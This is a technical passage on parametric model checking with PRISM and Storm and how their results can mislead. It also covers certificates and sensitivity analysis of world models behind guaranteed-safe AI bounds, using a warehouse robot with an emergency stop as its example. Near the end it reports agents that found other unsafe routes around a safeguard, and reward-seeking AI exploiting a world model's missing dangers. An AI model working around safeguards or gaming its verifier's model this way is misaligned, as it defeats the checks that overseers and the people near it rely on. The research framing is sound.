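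1 − x ≤ e^(−x) ≤ 1 − x + x²/2.

It also removes the states without waiting time, so that every remaining step takes time δ. If the bounds are inconclusive, it divides the region or shortens the time step. Dividing the region alone may never be enough, because smaller regions do not reduce the error from the time steps.

Van de Glind and colleagues tested six Markov automata with 117 to 1,675 states and one or two parameters, and three continuous-time chains without choices. All 30 checks of whole regions gave a definite answer, most within seconds. But every check for a robust policy and every check of demonic satisfaction returned "violated". The program rules out a robust policy by finding a parameter value at which even the best policy fails, so it can't rule one out in a case like the two-action example, where each value has a good policy but no single policy works for both.

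The program also divided each region into values that meet the requirement and values that don't. The table shows the results for the Markov automata after at most 15 minutes. The last column gives the share of the region left undecided, first for "some policy" and then for "every policy".

| Model | Some policy meets the requirement | Every policy does | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| erlang | 31.1% | 0% | under 0.01%, 0% |
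| jobs | 41.6% | 0% | 0.7%, 0% |
| stream | 83.0% | 49.4% | 0.7%, 1.0% |
| polling | 90.0% | 19.9% | 1.7%, 1.7% |
| flexible manufacturing | 68.7% | 68.7% | 2.2%, 2.2% |
| readers and writers | 61.7% | 61.7% | 35.2%, 35.2% |

Van de Glind and colleagues call the analysis behind the "some policy" column "robust", but it treats each parameter value separately and so establishes angelic satisfaction. The 90% for the polling system is the share of values for which some policy works, and that policy may differ from one value to the next.

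The 15 runs included three on continuous-time chains, and 12 of the 15 reached the time limit before classifying the intended 99.99% of the region. For continuous-time chains without choices, the older tool PRISM-PSY is the better option if it supports the model. It classified 99.9% of the region in 67 seconds on one benchmark and 20 seconds on another. On the same benchmarks, the new program classified 73.4% and 89.1% in 15 minutes. PRISM-PSY doesn't divide time into steps, but it can't analyse Markov automata or models in which the transition probabilities themselves are uncertain.

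## Running PRISM and Storm and checking what their output proves

PRISM and Storm can do most of the calculations described so far. Their results take up only a line or two and can look more certain than the calculation justifies. The retransmission protocol is a good test case because we know its exact failure probability, 1 − (1 − (1 − pK·pL)⁵)², and can compare every answer with it.

### Current versions

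PRISM 4.11 came out on 9 October 2026. Its main changes are to rewards, file formats and linear programming for MDPs, not to parametric models. Storm 1.14.0, released on 20 August 2026, reorganises many settings. Two Storm releases from earlier that year are more relevant here. Storm 1.12.0, released in March, improved the verification of parametric models and added interval Markov chains, and Storm 1.13.0, released in May, added bounded model checking for interval models.

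Storm has a separate program for parametric models, storm-pars. Its command line was completely reworked in version 1.9.0, according to Storm's release notes (2024), so commands from older papers and tutorials may no longer work. The commands below follow Storm's documentation, which still shows sample runs from November 2023, made with a development version numbered 1.8.2. Anyone using a newer release should check the commands against the program's built-in help.

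### Formulas and truth values in PRISM

In a PRISM model, a parameter is a constant without a value, such as `const double pK;`. The switch -param names the parameters and their ranges:

```
prism brp.pm brp.props -param pK=0.1:0.9,pL=0.1:0.9
```

The first file contains the model and the second the property. If the property is P=? [F s=5], which asks for the probability that the sender enters its error state, PRISM returns the solution function. PRISM's *Parametric Model Checking*, a page of the manual, gives this example of the output format:

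```
Result: ([0.0,1.0]): { 2 x - 5 | 8 x - 12 }
```

The interval is the region, and the vertical bar separates the numerator from the denominator, so the result is (2x − 5)/(8x − 12). The manual's explanation misprints the denominator as 8x − 2. If the user gives no range, PRISM assumes 0 to 1, including the end points, where transitions can disappear. The feature works only from the command line and doesn't cover properties with a deadline.

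PRISM calculates these formulas for Markov chains without rounding errors. But to decide whether a yes-or-no property such as P<=0.01 [F s=5] holds throughout a region, it tests values at the region's edges and at some random points inside it (five by default). According to the manual, the resulting truth values are only approximate.

Testing individual parameter values in PRISM can miss a violation. The small chain from earlier fails with probability p · (1 − p) · q, where p ranges from 0.3 to 0.6 and q from 0.6 to 0.7. The guarantee that this probability stays below 0.17 holds at all four corners of the region but fails in about 7.6% of its area. If PRISM tests the corners and five uniformly random points, it misses the violation with probability 0.924⁵, or about 67%.

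The option -paramrandompoints raises the number of random points. A thousand points would almost certainly expose this violation, but no number of points can prove that a property holds throughout a region. A "true" from PRISM is therefore only evidence that it holds, although a single violating point is enough to disprove it. For a proof, one can use PRISM to compute the formula and then find its maximum by other means, such as a constraint solver. This doesn't work as well for parametric MDPs, because PRISM also relies on sampled points when it computes their values.

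Another option, -paramprecision, sets how much of the parameter space PRISM may leave undecided. The default is 5%.

### Solution functions and verification in Storm

In storm-pars, the user must always choose a mode. This command computes the solution function:

```
storm-pars --mode solutionfunction --prism brp.pm --prop 'P=? [F s=5]'
```

In the documented run, Storm took 0.006 seconds and printed the same ten terms as the expanded formula given earlier, in a different order and with "/(1)" at the end because the denominator is 1.

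Region verification needs a threshold and a region:

```
storm-pars --mode verification --region "0.1 <= pL <= 0.9, 0.1 <= pK <= 0.9" --prism brp.pm --prop 'P<=0.9999 [F s=5]'
```

Storm prints "Formula is satisfied by all parameter instantiations." This agrees with the formula, which gives a maximum failure probability of about 0.9976, when both reliabilities are 0.1. Checking the 1% guarantee over the range from 0.835 to 0.865 requires changing the threshold to 0.01 and the region to that range.

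With a threshold of 0.99, the answer becomes "Formula is not satisfied by all parameter instantiations." This answer doesn't give a violating point or show how much of the parameter region violates the guarantee. It may also be a false alarm, because lifting uses bounds that can be too pessimistic. Finding a violating point rules that out, and here the corner (0.1, 0.1) is one.

An ordinary model check at that point settles the question. *Parametric Models*, in the documentation for Storm's Python interface, stormpy, shows how to do this. The user assigns a number to each parameter, and the program builds the corresponding ordinary chain and analyses it.

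The same interface can print the conditions under which a region is graph-preserving. For the die simulated with two coins, neither p nor q may equal 0 or 1. Comparing these conditions with the region takes a minute and is worth doing because Storm typically assumes that they hold.

### Searching for a point

Feasibility mode looks for parameter values that satisfy a property:

```
storm-pars --mode feasibility --feasibility:method pla --region "0.1 <= pL <= 0.9, 0.1 <= pK <= 0.9" --prism brp.pm --prop 'P<=0.01 [F s=5]'
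```

Here pla stands for parameter lifting. Storm finds a point where both reliabilities are 17/20, or 0.85, and the failure probability is about 0.00329. A safety analyst usually wants a point that violates the property, so they have to reverse it, for example to P>0.01. Otherwise Storm returns a point that satisfies the original property, which proves nothing about the rest of the region.

Storm prints the result as 947822915828163/288230376151711744, which is a rounded floating-point number written as a fraction and is correct to at least ten digits. Its denominator is 2⁵⁸, whereas the exact value at 17/20 has the denominator 400¹⁰.

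The mode can also search for a minimum or maximum. With the property P=? [F s=5] and the options `--direction min --guarantee 0.0001 abs`, Storm returns 0.000573, which is guaranteed to be within 0.0001 of the true minimum. The formula gives a minimum of 0.000495, so the guarantee holds. For a safety case, the direction should be max. If Storm then returns v, the worst failure probability in the region is at most v + 0.0001, which is more informative than a yes or no answer.

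The alternative method, gd, uses gradient descent and doesn't accept a region, so it may return a point outside the range the analyst cares about.

Storm's experimental monotonicity mode offers a second way to check a verification result. For the protocol, it prints "pK MonDecr; pL MonDecr", meaning that the checked value decreases monotonically in both parameters, so an ordinary check at the corner of the box where both are lowest is enough.

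### A partitioning run that misses the unsafe corner

With the mode set to partitioning, Storm divides the region into safe, unsafe and undecided boxes. In the documented run, the property is again P<=0.99 [F s=5] and both reliabilities range from 0.1 to 0.9. Storm reports that 95.3125% of the area satisfies the property, 0% violates it and 4.6875% is unknown.

A hurried reader might conclude that nothing in the region is unsafe. But the property fails whenever a chunk fails with probability above 0.9, which happens when pK·pL is below about 0.02085. The share of the area where this is the case is

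(0.02085 · ln 2.085 − 0.1 · 0.1085) / 0.64 ≈ 0.0070,

or about 0.70%, and it includes the corner (0.1, 0.1). Storm's "0%" is the share that it has *proved* unsafe.

Storm stops once it has classified 95% of the area. Its text picture shows the undecided part as three squares in the corner, each with sides of 0.1. Storm had already cut these squares into 12 smaller boxes. Seven of the 12 are entirely safe by the formula, so Storm had apparently not checked the boxes when it passed the 95% mark. The table shows how the run would have continued if Storm had kept cutting undecided boxes into quarters.

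| | Safe | Unsafe | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documented run | 95.31% | 0% | 4.69% |
| One more round | 98.05% | 0% | 1.95% |
| Two more rounds | 98.83% | 0.29% | 0.88% |
| True shares | 99.30% | 0.70% | – |

The option `--partitioning:terminationCondition 0.01` raises the target to 99%, which would reveal some of the unsafe area here. In a model without a known formula, nobody can tell in advance which target is high enough. It is better to separately verify each undecided box that contains plausible parameter values.

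### When the iteration stops too early

An ordinary model check can be wrong too. Value iteration, the default method for MDPs in PRISM, starts with a value of 0 for every state except the target. In each round, it recalculates every state's value from its successors' values, and it stops when the values hardly change.

Suppose the warehouse robot may collide with probability at most one in a million per trip. Its probability of still moving after a minute is 0.9, and its collision probability per minute is 1.2 · 10⁻⁷. The true risk per trip is ten times as high, 1.2 · 10⁻⁶, so the guarantee fails. Value iteration computes

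new x = 0.9 · old x + 1.2 · 10⁻⁷.

The first round raises x from 0 to 1.2 · 10⁻⁷. If the program stops when a round changes x by less than 10⁻⁶, it stops after this one, giving a tenth of the true risk and reporting that the guarantee is satisfied.

PRISM avoids this error by default, but switching to -absolute removes this protection. According to PRISM's *Solution methods and options*, the default is to stop when the change is less than 10⁻⁶ of the value itself. For the robot, this takes about 110 rounds and gives an answer correct to about one part in 100,000.

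The relative test fails on systems that run for a long time. For example, if a system continues with probability 0.999999 and fails with probability 1.5 · 10⁻¹² in each step, its true failure probability is 1.5 · 10⁻⁶. The relative change drops below 10⁻⁶ after about 693,000 rounds, when x is only 0.75 · 10⁻⁶, half its true value. PRISM would stop with an error after 10,000 rounds, but a user who raised this limit would get a false "yes". Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues (2025), in *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs*, point out that the result of standard value iteration can be arbitrarily wrong, whatever the tolerance.

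### Rounding and programming errors

Computers usually store probabilities as floating-point numbers with about 16 significant digits. The rounding errors are usually far smaller than the errors from stopping too early, but they can still reverse a verdict when the result is close to the threshold. If the robot's m is 0.9 and its c is 0.001, its collision probability is exactly 0.01, and a guarantee of "at most 0.01" holds. In floating-point arithmetic, 1 − 0.9 is slightly below 0.1, so c / (1 − m) comes out as 0.010000000000000002 and the guarantee appears to fail.

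Even methods meant to give reliable bounds have contained ordinary mistakes. Kohlen and colleagues report that the published pseudocode for sound value iteration had an omission that affected only one of 78 benchmark models. They also found that the checker mcsta never finishes on some inputs when it calculates expected rewards. Storm's *Releases* page lists a bug fix in version 1.8.0 for another improved form of value iteration.

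### Exact arithmetic and two-sided bounds

The simplest remedy is to calculate with exact fractions, which Storm does with the option `--exact` for supported models and properties. According to Storm's *Troubleshooting* page, this can take much longer. The page also suggests tightening the tolerance, for example with `--precision 1e-6`, but that tolerance is as large as a threshold of one in a million.

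Interval iteration runs two calculations at once, one starting from 0 and the other from 1. The true value lies between them, and the program stops when they are close enough. For the robot with a true risk of 1.2 · 10⁻⁶, the lower value passes one in a million after 18 rounds, which already disproves the guarantee. Proving a guarantee requires the upper value to fall below the threshold. In PRISM, the switch `-intervaliter` turns on interval iteration.

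The upper calculation can get stuck if a policy can keep the system in a loop forever, because every state in the loop keeps the value 1 of its successor. The program has to find and merge such loops first, and that step can also go wrong.

Kohlen and colleagues therefore proved the whole method correct in Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs step by step. Their proof extends from the theory of MDPs down to low-level code with floating-point numbers. The code always rounds the lower values down and the upper values up, so rounding can widen the interval but the true value stays inside it. They built the code into mcsta, where its speed was competitive with unverified tools.

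### Certificates

A large program can produce evidence for its results that a small program can check, so the large program itself does not have to be proved correct. Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues developed such certificates and added them to Storm (*Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*, 2025).

A certificate for an upper bound assigns a number to every state, with 1 for the target. The checker tests whether the average over the next step, for every action, is no higher than the number for the present state. If this holds everywhere, no state's true probability exceeds its number. For the original robot with two speeds, let the number be 0.0085 while it is moving and 0 once it has arrived:

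normal speed: 0.9 · 0.0085 + 0.0008 = 0.00845
low speed: 0.95 · 0.0085 + 0.0003 = 0.008375

Both results are below 0.0085, so the collision probability is at most 0.85% under every policy. This conclusion doesn't depend on how 0.0085 was obtained.

A lower bound needs more than a reversed inequality. The arrived state's only successor is itself, so that alone would let us assign it 1 and "prove" that the robot always collides. The certificate therefore also gives an upper limit on each state's distance to the target, and a state's lower bound can be positive only if this limit is finite. The arrived state cannot reach the target, so its lower bound must be 0.

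Parameter lifting turns region verification into an MDP problem, so the same kind of certificate can support a proof for a whole region. For the chain with failure probability p · (1 − p) · q, the values 0.294, 0.49 and 0.7 for its three states certify the lifted bound of 29.4%. In the first state, for instance, the two actions give 0.3 × 0.49 and 0.6 × 0.49, and neither exceeds 0.294. If the region has been split, each box needs its own certificate. Someone must also check that the lifted MDPs match the parametric model.

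Chatterjee and colleagues tested their method on 447 ordinary MDP problems, with a limit of 15 minutes each. Interval iteration with normal rounding produced many invalid certificates, because a tiny rounding error can break one of the inequalities. Policy iteration with exact fractions produced only valid ones. Between them, policy iteration and a version of interval iteration with safer rounding solved and certified 396 problems. Producing a certificate typically took up to twice as long as an uncertified run for policy iteration, and 1.5 to 4 times as long for interval iteration with safer rounding.

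The certificate checker has been proved correct in Isabelle, and it usually takes less than 30 seconds for a model with up to a million states. It checks the list of states and transitions that Storm exports, but the translation of the PRISM file into that list and the reading of the exported files are unverified. If Storm translates the model incorrectly, the certificate can therefore be valid for the wrong MDP.

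*Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective ω-regular Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) extends certificates to combinations of requirements, including requirements on a system's long-run behaviour. The programs that check certificates can also have bugs. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), AI agents built formally verified checkers for the proofs of logic solvers. In a test with deliberately altered code, a version of an early design that printed "verified" for every rejected proof still passed formal verification, because the verification did not cover the final step of printing the result.

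### A checklist for reported results

- Ask for the model file, the property, the region, the tool's version and the full command, and run it again.
- Check that the region contains the nominal values and that no transition in it appears or disappears.
- Find out whether the answer comes from a proof or from sampled points. A PRISM truth value over a region comes from sampled points.
- If the guarantee failed, ask for the violating values and confirm them with an ordinary model check.
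- If the result is a partition, look at where the undecided boxes are, and treat "0% unsafe" as "none found yet".
- Compare the distance between the result and the threshold with the numerical tolerance. If they are of similar size, insist on exact arithmetic or two-sided bounds.
- Evaluate a few points, including the corners of the region, in the other tool. PRISM and Storm share the same modelling language, so this takes little work.
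- For a result that people's safety depends on, ask for a certificate and have someone else check it.

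## Testing the world model behind an AI safety guarantee

In guaranteed-safe AI, the verifier checks the AI system against a world model, whose probabilities may describe shoppers, forklifts or power failures. The methods in the earlier sections can show how wrong those probabilities can be before the safety bound fails.

### How the proposals treat uncertainty

Dalrymple and colleagues want a world model to represent two kinds of uncertainty. Bayesian uncertainty comes with probabilities, such as a 70% chance that the floor is dry. Knightian uncertainty is a set of possibilities without probabilities, and the guarantee has to hold for every one of them. They suggest using Knightian uncertainty for human behaviour, because they doubt that anyone can build a model of it that is both accurate and readable. The world model would include a set of possible behaviours for each person, and the verifier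 would check the specification against all of them.

This is why their world model can return a set of distributions, much as an interval Markov chain does. Their definition also allows a set of whole world models, such as a parametric model together with a region of parameter values. In a parametric model, several states can depend on the same unknown quantity.

Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, comes closer still to region verification. This is the founding thesis of a research programme at ARIA, a British public research funder. It asks for proofs of the form

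for all θ in Θ: l(θ) ≤ P(B | A) ≤ u(θ),

where A is a condition on the system at one time and B is an outcome at another. If θ stands for the uncertain probabilities, Θ is a region, and the bounds may vary with θ, as a solution function does. A footnote warns that even a fully transparent model has free parameters, which can encode bias in ways that are hard to notice.

Neither document proposes calculating how large Θ can become before the bound fails, or which parameter matters most. The ARIA thesis's one sensitivity plot is for a game-theoretic model of whether rival developers choose safe designs. It shows the game changing from a prisoner's dilemma to one without any conflict as the assumed probability of an accident with mainstream AI changes.

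In its second thesis, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* of May 2026, the programme moves £18 million from fine-tuning AI models to building verification tools and makes cybersecurity the first application. Ammann expects trust to rest mainly on the specifications and assumptions once AI systems produce most proofs, and therefore calls for tools that help people find hidden assumptions and counterexamples. Sensitivity analysis would suit this purpose well, but the thesis doesn't propose it.

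### Probabilistic model checking of AI systems

Dalrymple and colleagues note that engineers have written world models by hand for aircraft controllers and self-driving cars. The work on agents built on large language models is more recent. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies and found no system that gives formal safety guarantees for whole tasks. Only one of the 38 deals with probabilistic safety, and none uses a checker like PRISM on an agent's plans.

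*ProbGuard* (2025) models an agent and its environment as a system with random transitions, and uses the model to warn of unsafe behaviour while the agent is running. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) describes text generation as a Markov chain in PRISM's language. The probabilities come from the language model, so the chain contains no uncertain environment.

*Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) is the work closest in form to a guaranteed-safe AI bound. Its tool describes a state of an MDP to a language model in words and reads the reply as an action. It builds only the part of the MDP that these actions can reach, and Storm checks that part against a safety property. The MDP serves as the world model, the property as the specification and Storm as the verifier. Since the policy is fixed, an analyst could replace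 the MDP's probabilities with parameters and calculate how far they can vary before the property fails.

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) studies changes in the transition probabilities. Its program, TraceToChain, groups an agent's recorded steps into states and counts the transitions between them. It tests whether the next step depends on more than the present state, and puts an interval around each probability. It also estimates how the agent's success rate responds to a small change in the transitions, such as when developers add a fallback tool.

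These results measure task completion, not harm. In seven controlled test cases, the fitted chains mispredicted the probability of success within a given number of steps by up to 5.3 percentage points. An error that large may be acceptable when comparing two customer-service agents, but not when the permitted probability of harm is 0.2%.

TraceToChain also adds 1 to every count so that no transition gets probability zero. With eight groups, a fatal failure that never happened in 990 visits to a state gets a probability of 1 / (990 + 8 + 2), or 0.1% per visit. A safety bound based on such a chain could depend more on these added counts than on the data.

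Nobody seems to have published a margin for a guaranteed-safe AI bound. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) describes something similar as a goal. A warehouse delivery robot would learn its world model while a verifier tracks the margin by which the robot meets its specification, given the model's uncertainty. If the margin became too small, the verifier could reject a risky update or send the robot to collect more data. The paper sets out a research agenda and doesn't test the idea.

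### A warehouse robot with an emergency stop

In an example with invented numbers, a trained controller steers a warehouse robot for 1,000 steps per run. In each step, a person enters the robot's path with probability h = 0.0001. The emergency stop then works with probability c = 0.99, and if it fails, the robot harms the person. The guarantee allows harm in at most 0.2% of runs.

The probability of harm in one step is h(1 − c), or one in a million. The robot has to get through 1,000 steps, so

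harm = 1 − (1 − h(1 − c))¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0010.

This is half the threshold of 0.002. Solving for the limit shows that the guarantee holds exactly when

h(1 − c) ≤ 1 − 0.998^(1/1000) ≈ 0.000002002.

If c stays at 0.99, h can double to 0.0002. If h stays at 0.0001, c can fall only to 0.98. That fall doubles the stop's failure rate, so the two margins are equal in relative terms. If h and the stop's failure rate rise by the same factor, that factor can be at most √2.002, or about 1.41.

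| Assumption | Harm per run | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal values | 0.100% | holds |
| h doubles to 0.0002 | 0.1998% | just holds |
| c falls to 0.98 | 0.1998% | just holds |
| h rises to 0.00015 and c falls to 0.985 | 0.225% | fails |

The derivatives at the nominal values are about 10 for h and −0.1 for c. The first is a hundred times as large in magnitude only because h is so much smaller than 1 − c, so the difference doesn't mean that h is a hundred times as important.

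If the observed rates match the nominal ones and each Clopper-Pearson limit has 97.5% confidence, the operator needs data from about 320,000 steps and 3,200 tests of the stop to support the guarantee. A person would get in the way in 32 of the steps, and the stop would fail in 32 of the tests. The upper limit on h would then be 0.0001412 and the lower limit on c would be 0.9859, with 95% joint confidence. At these limits, the probability of harm is 0.199%. Because that probability rises with h and falls with c, this one calculation proves the guarantee for the whole region.

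### A failure that lasts the whole run

The formula assumes that the stop gets a fresh chance to work each time. But a broken cable could disable it for the entire run. Let b be the probability that the stop is dead from the start. Then

harm = (1 − b) · [1 − (1 − h(1 − c))¹⁰⁰⁰] + b · [1 − (1 − h)¹⁰⁰⁰].

With a dead stop, the robot harms someone in about 9.5% of runs. At the nominal values of h and c, the formula becomes roughly 0.0010 + 0.0942b, which reaches the threshold at b = 1.06%. The original model had no symbol for this failure, so varying h and c could not have revealed it.

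The 1.06% is close to the 0.01 by which c can fall because the robot meets only 0.1 people per run on average and so rarely needs the stop more than once. It therefore makes little difference whether a stop fails because of a brief fault or because it has been dead since the morning. If the engineers had tested stops on randomly chosen robots during normal work, the 1% failure rate would already include dead stops, and the original bound would be about right.

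The danger is in tests that leave out dead stops. Pressing the button 3,200 times on one working robot gives a good estimate of c but almost no information about b. Testing robots only after maintenance has a similar effect. To show with 95% confidence that b is below 1.06%, the operator needs about 280 separate, randomly chosen runs with no dead stops. Run logs are a poor substitute because two or more people get in the way in only about one run in 200, so the logs seldom show repeated failures.

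Common causes of failure matter far more when the design relies on redundancy, as with the two sensors that a single power cut could disable. Suppose the robot has a second stop, also with c = 0.99, and the two fail independently. The probability of harm per run then falls to 0.001%. If a shared power supply disables both stops in 0.1% of runs, it adds 0.0095 percentage points, almost ten times the probability of harm when the stops fail independently.

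Dalrymple and colleagues suggest similar redundancy, using several AI models to look for malicious inputs. The independence of the models' errors is doubtful, because models trained on similar data may well miss the same inputs.

A stricter threshold leaves less room for such omissions. One specification in Dalrymple's thesis requires the probability of harm caused by the AI to be less than 0.0001. At that threshold, the robot's guarantee would fail if the stop were dead in about one run in 950, even if the stop never failed in any other way.

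### Can a world model be both realistic and checkable?

The robot's world has two or three uncertain numbers, while a realistic one may have continuous positions, thousands of people and a changing layout. Dalrymple wants a modelling language that allows infinitely many dimensions. Region verification works only on finite chains, and the certificates for continuous states described earlier have only worked for one-dimensional walks.

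The usual answer is to model only what matters for the specification. Nora Ammann, who directs the ARIA programme, defends this approach in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), arguing that a world model should be a sound overapproximation, meaning that it allows everything that can really happen and usually more. For example, to guarantee that a virus can't infect people, it would be enough to show that none of its proteins can get it into a human cell, without simulating a human body. This test would also rule out some useful gene therapies, but the guarantee would be sound.

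Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where the framework's paper was drafted, calls it "risible" to claim that such models can be both sound and informative. The warehouse robot shows that his objection is serious. If the model assumes nothing about people, someone could walk in front of the robot at every time step. The bound on the probability of harm is then 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or 99.996%, which is sound but uninformative.

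The guarantee can also hold under a weaker assumption than a fixed h. Suppose at most five people enter the robot's path per run, at any time. The probability of harm is then at most 1 − c⁵, so the guarantee holds if c is at least 0.9996. Nobody has to predict human behaviour, but the stop has to be much more reliable. Showing that it is, with 95% confidence, takes about 7,500 tests without a failure.

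A gate could enforce the limit of five. Steve Omohundro, who also co-wrote the framework, similarly answers critics by arguing that engineers design systems so that simple models are good enough. Omohundro's example is a DNA synthesis machine that makes only sequences on an approved list. The machine doesn't have to work out which sequences are dangerous, although someone still has to draw up the list.

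Ammann concedes that the approach suits fields with solid science, such as electricity grids and supply chains, but is a poor fit for chatbots or situations where much depends on what particular individuals do. Hatfield-Dodds objects that advocates point to closed domains when they discuss feasibility and to advanced AI in general when they argue for urgency. Ammann replies that securing critical infrastructure would limit the damage a rogue AI could do, and that many narrow applications could add up to broad coverage. This is a reasonable case for building the narrow applications, but it does not explain how to guarantee the safety of a general-purpose assistant.

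Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably only if the world is predictable enough to model. Even if this is true, the accurate model may exist only inside the AI system, where nobody can find an h or a c to vary. Their scale of world models runs from black-box simulators, through causal models that experts have fully audited, to models verified against the laws of physics. An analyst can run a black-box simulator with many different inputs, but the parameters in its neural network usually don't correspond to any assumption an engineer could measure.

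### Missing states

Delgrange gives an example of an error that no change to existing probabilities would repair. A robot trained in a warehouse's main corridor discovers a shortcut that it has rarely visited. The world model includes no forklifts there, so it predicts that the shortcut is safe, but forklifts do use it. An AI system that searches for high rewards may seek out such gaps, since a route looks especially good when the model leaves out its dangers. Delgrange proposes that the verifier mark the shortcut as uncertified until there is enough data.

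Omissions may become more common as AI systems write more of the world models. Delgrange proposes that language models generate PRISM programs as world models. On one benchmark reviewed by Dantas and colleagues, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning. Newer language models should do better, but a program that runs without errors can still describe the warehouse incorrectly.

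If an analyst suspects that the model is missing an event, they can add it with a symbolic probability, as was done for b, and calculate how large that probability must be to break the guarantee. The result often settles whether the event needs further study. For errors that nobody has thought of, Dalrymple and colleagues offer a cruder bound. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, a policy proved safe for n steps is actually safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ.

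For the robot, the modelled risk of 0.1% leaves another 0.1% for errors in the model. By the same reasoning, ε can be at most about one in a million. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 runs without an event that the model rules out, and observers must be able to recognise such an event. The bound is pessimistic because it counts every error as harmful, but it gives a rough idea of how accurate a model has to be.

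### When the rates change after testing

Test results may not hold when conditions change. Dalrymple and colleagues say developers should assume that they will change, partly because powerful AI creates new situations. They recommend monitoring the system during operation and switching to a trustworthy backup if the world model appears to be wrong. Hatfield-Dodds likes monitoring but says it would be "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". However, the robot's guarantee covers only a region of values for h and c, so someone has to check that the real values are still in that region.

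The margins also show which quantities a monitor can track quickly enough. In 100 runs, the robot should meet about 10 people. An alarm that goes off at 16 or more gives a false alarm about 5% of the time and detects a doubling of h about 84% of the time. For c, an equally good test requires 1,000 uses of the stop, which takes about 10,000 runs. Every failure harms someone, so a doubled failure rate would harm about 20 people in that time. The operator therefore has to test the stop regularly without people in the way. A test before every run would also catch most stops that no longer work.

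Ammann's post describes a design that needs accurate predictions only a few steps ahead. An advanced controller operates as long as the verifier can show that a simpler backup controller could still bring the system to safety. Otherwise, the backup takes over. This limits the damage from slow changes and long-range prediction errors. But if the two controllers rely on the same brakes, a brake fault disables both.

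An adaptive opponent is harder to handle than a changing environment. Someone who wants to cause an accident chooses when to enter the robot's path rather than entering with probability h, so the limit of five people per run is more useful than an average. If the opponent can cut the cable to the stop, b may be 1, and a range based on ordinary faults no longer applies. Omohundro acknowledges that security against physical attacks requires a model of the device and a proof against a defined class of attackers.

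The AI system can also work around a safeguard on its own. Dantas and colleagues studied agents that handle customer transactions and found that a safeguard blocked 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. A blocking rate measured on single actions is therefore a poor estimate of c for a whole task. Even if each attempt had an independent 94% chance of being blocked, at least one of ten attempts would get through 46% of the time.

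### How to report a guarantee

"The probability of harm is at most 0.2%" leaves out most of what a reader needs in order to judge the robot's safety. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that developers in other safety-critical industries have to state their assumptions so that regulators can challenge them. A report on the robot could look like this:

| Item | Entry for the robot |
|---|---|
| Requirement | Harm in at most 0.2% of runs of 1,000 steps |
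| System | This version of the controller; retraining requires a new check |
| Nominal result | 0.100%, with h = 0.0001 and c = 0.99 |
| Proved region | h up to 0.0001412 and c from 0.9859 upwards; at most 0.199% |
| Changes during a run | Covered, as long as h and c stay in the region |
| Single-parameter margins | h can rise to 0.0002, or c can fall to 0.98 |
| Joint margin | Both failure rates can rise by a factor of 1.41 |
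| Evidence | 320,000 steps with 32 people; 3,200 stop tests with 32 failures; 95% confidence in the region |
| Fixed assumptions | No dead stops, no forklifts, nobody tampers with the robot |
| Known limits of these assumptions | At nominal h and c, dead stops in 1.06% of runs break the guarantee |
| Monitoring | Count people every 100 runs; test the stop before each run |

The proved region uses nearly all of the joint margin, so the report should not suggest that the two can be added together. At the region's worst corner, the guarantee fails if the stop is dead in more than about 0.01% of runs, compared with 1.06% at the nominal values. An operator who can't rule out dead stops at that level should include b in the region and either collect more data or install a better stop.

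Most systems have several requirements, and Chi and colleagues point out that the same parameter values may violate more than one. For example, if more people enter the warehouse, the robot may cause more harm and deliver late. Each requirement therefore needs its own margin, and the region for the whole system should include only values that satisfy every requirement. Chi and colleagues check each requirement against its own worst policy. A fixed controller has only one policy, but if the report also covers an attacker's choices, the report should specify whether one attacker has to break all the requirements or only one.
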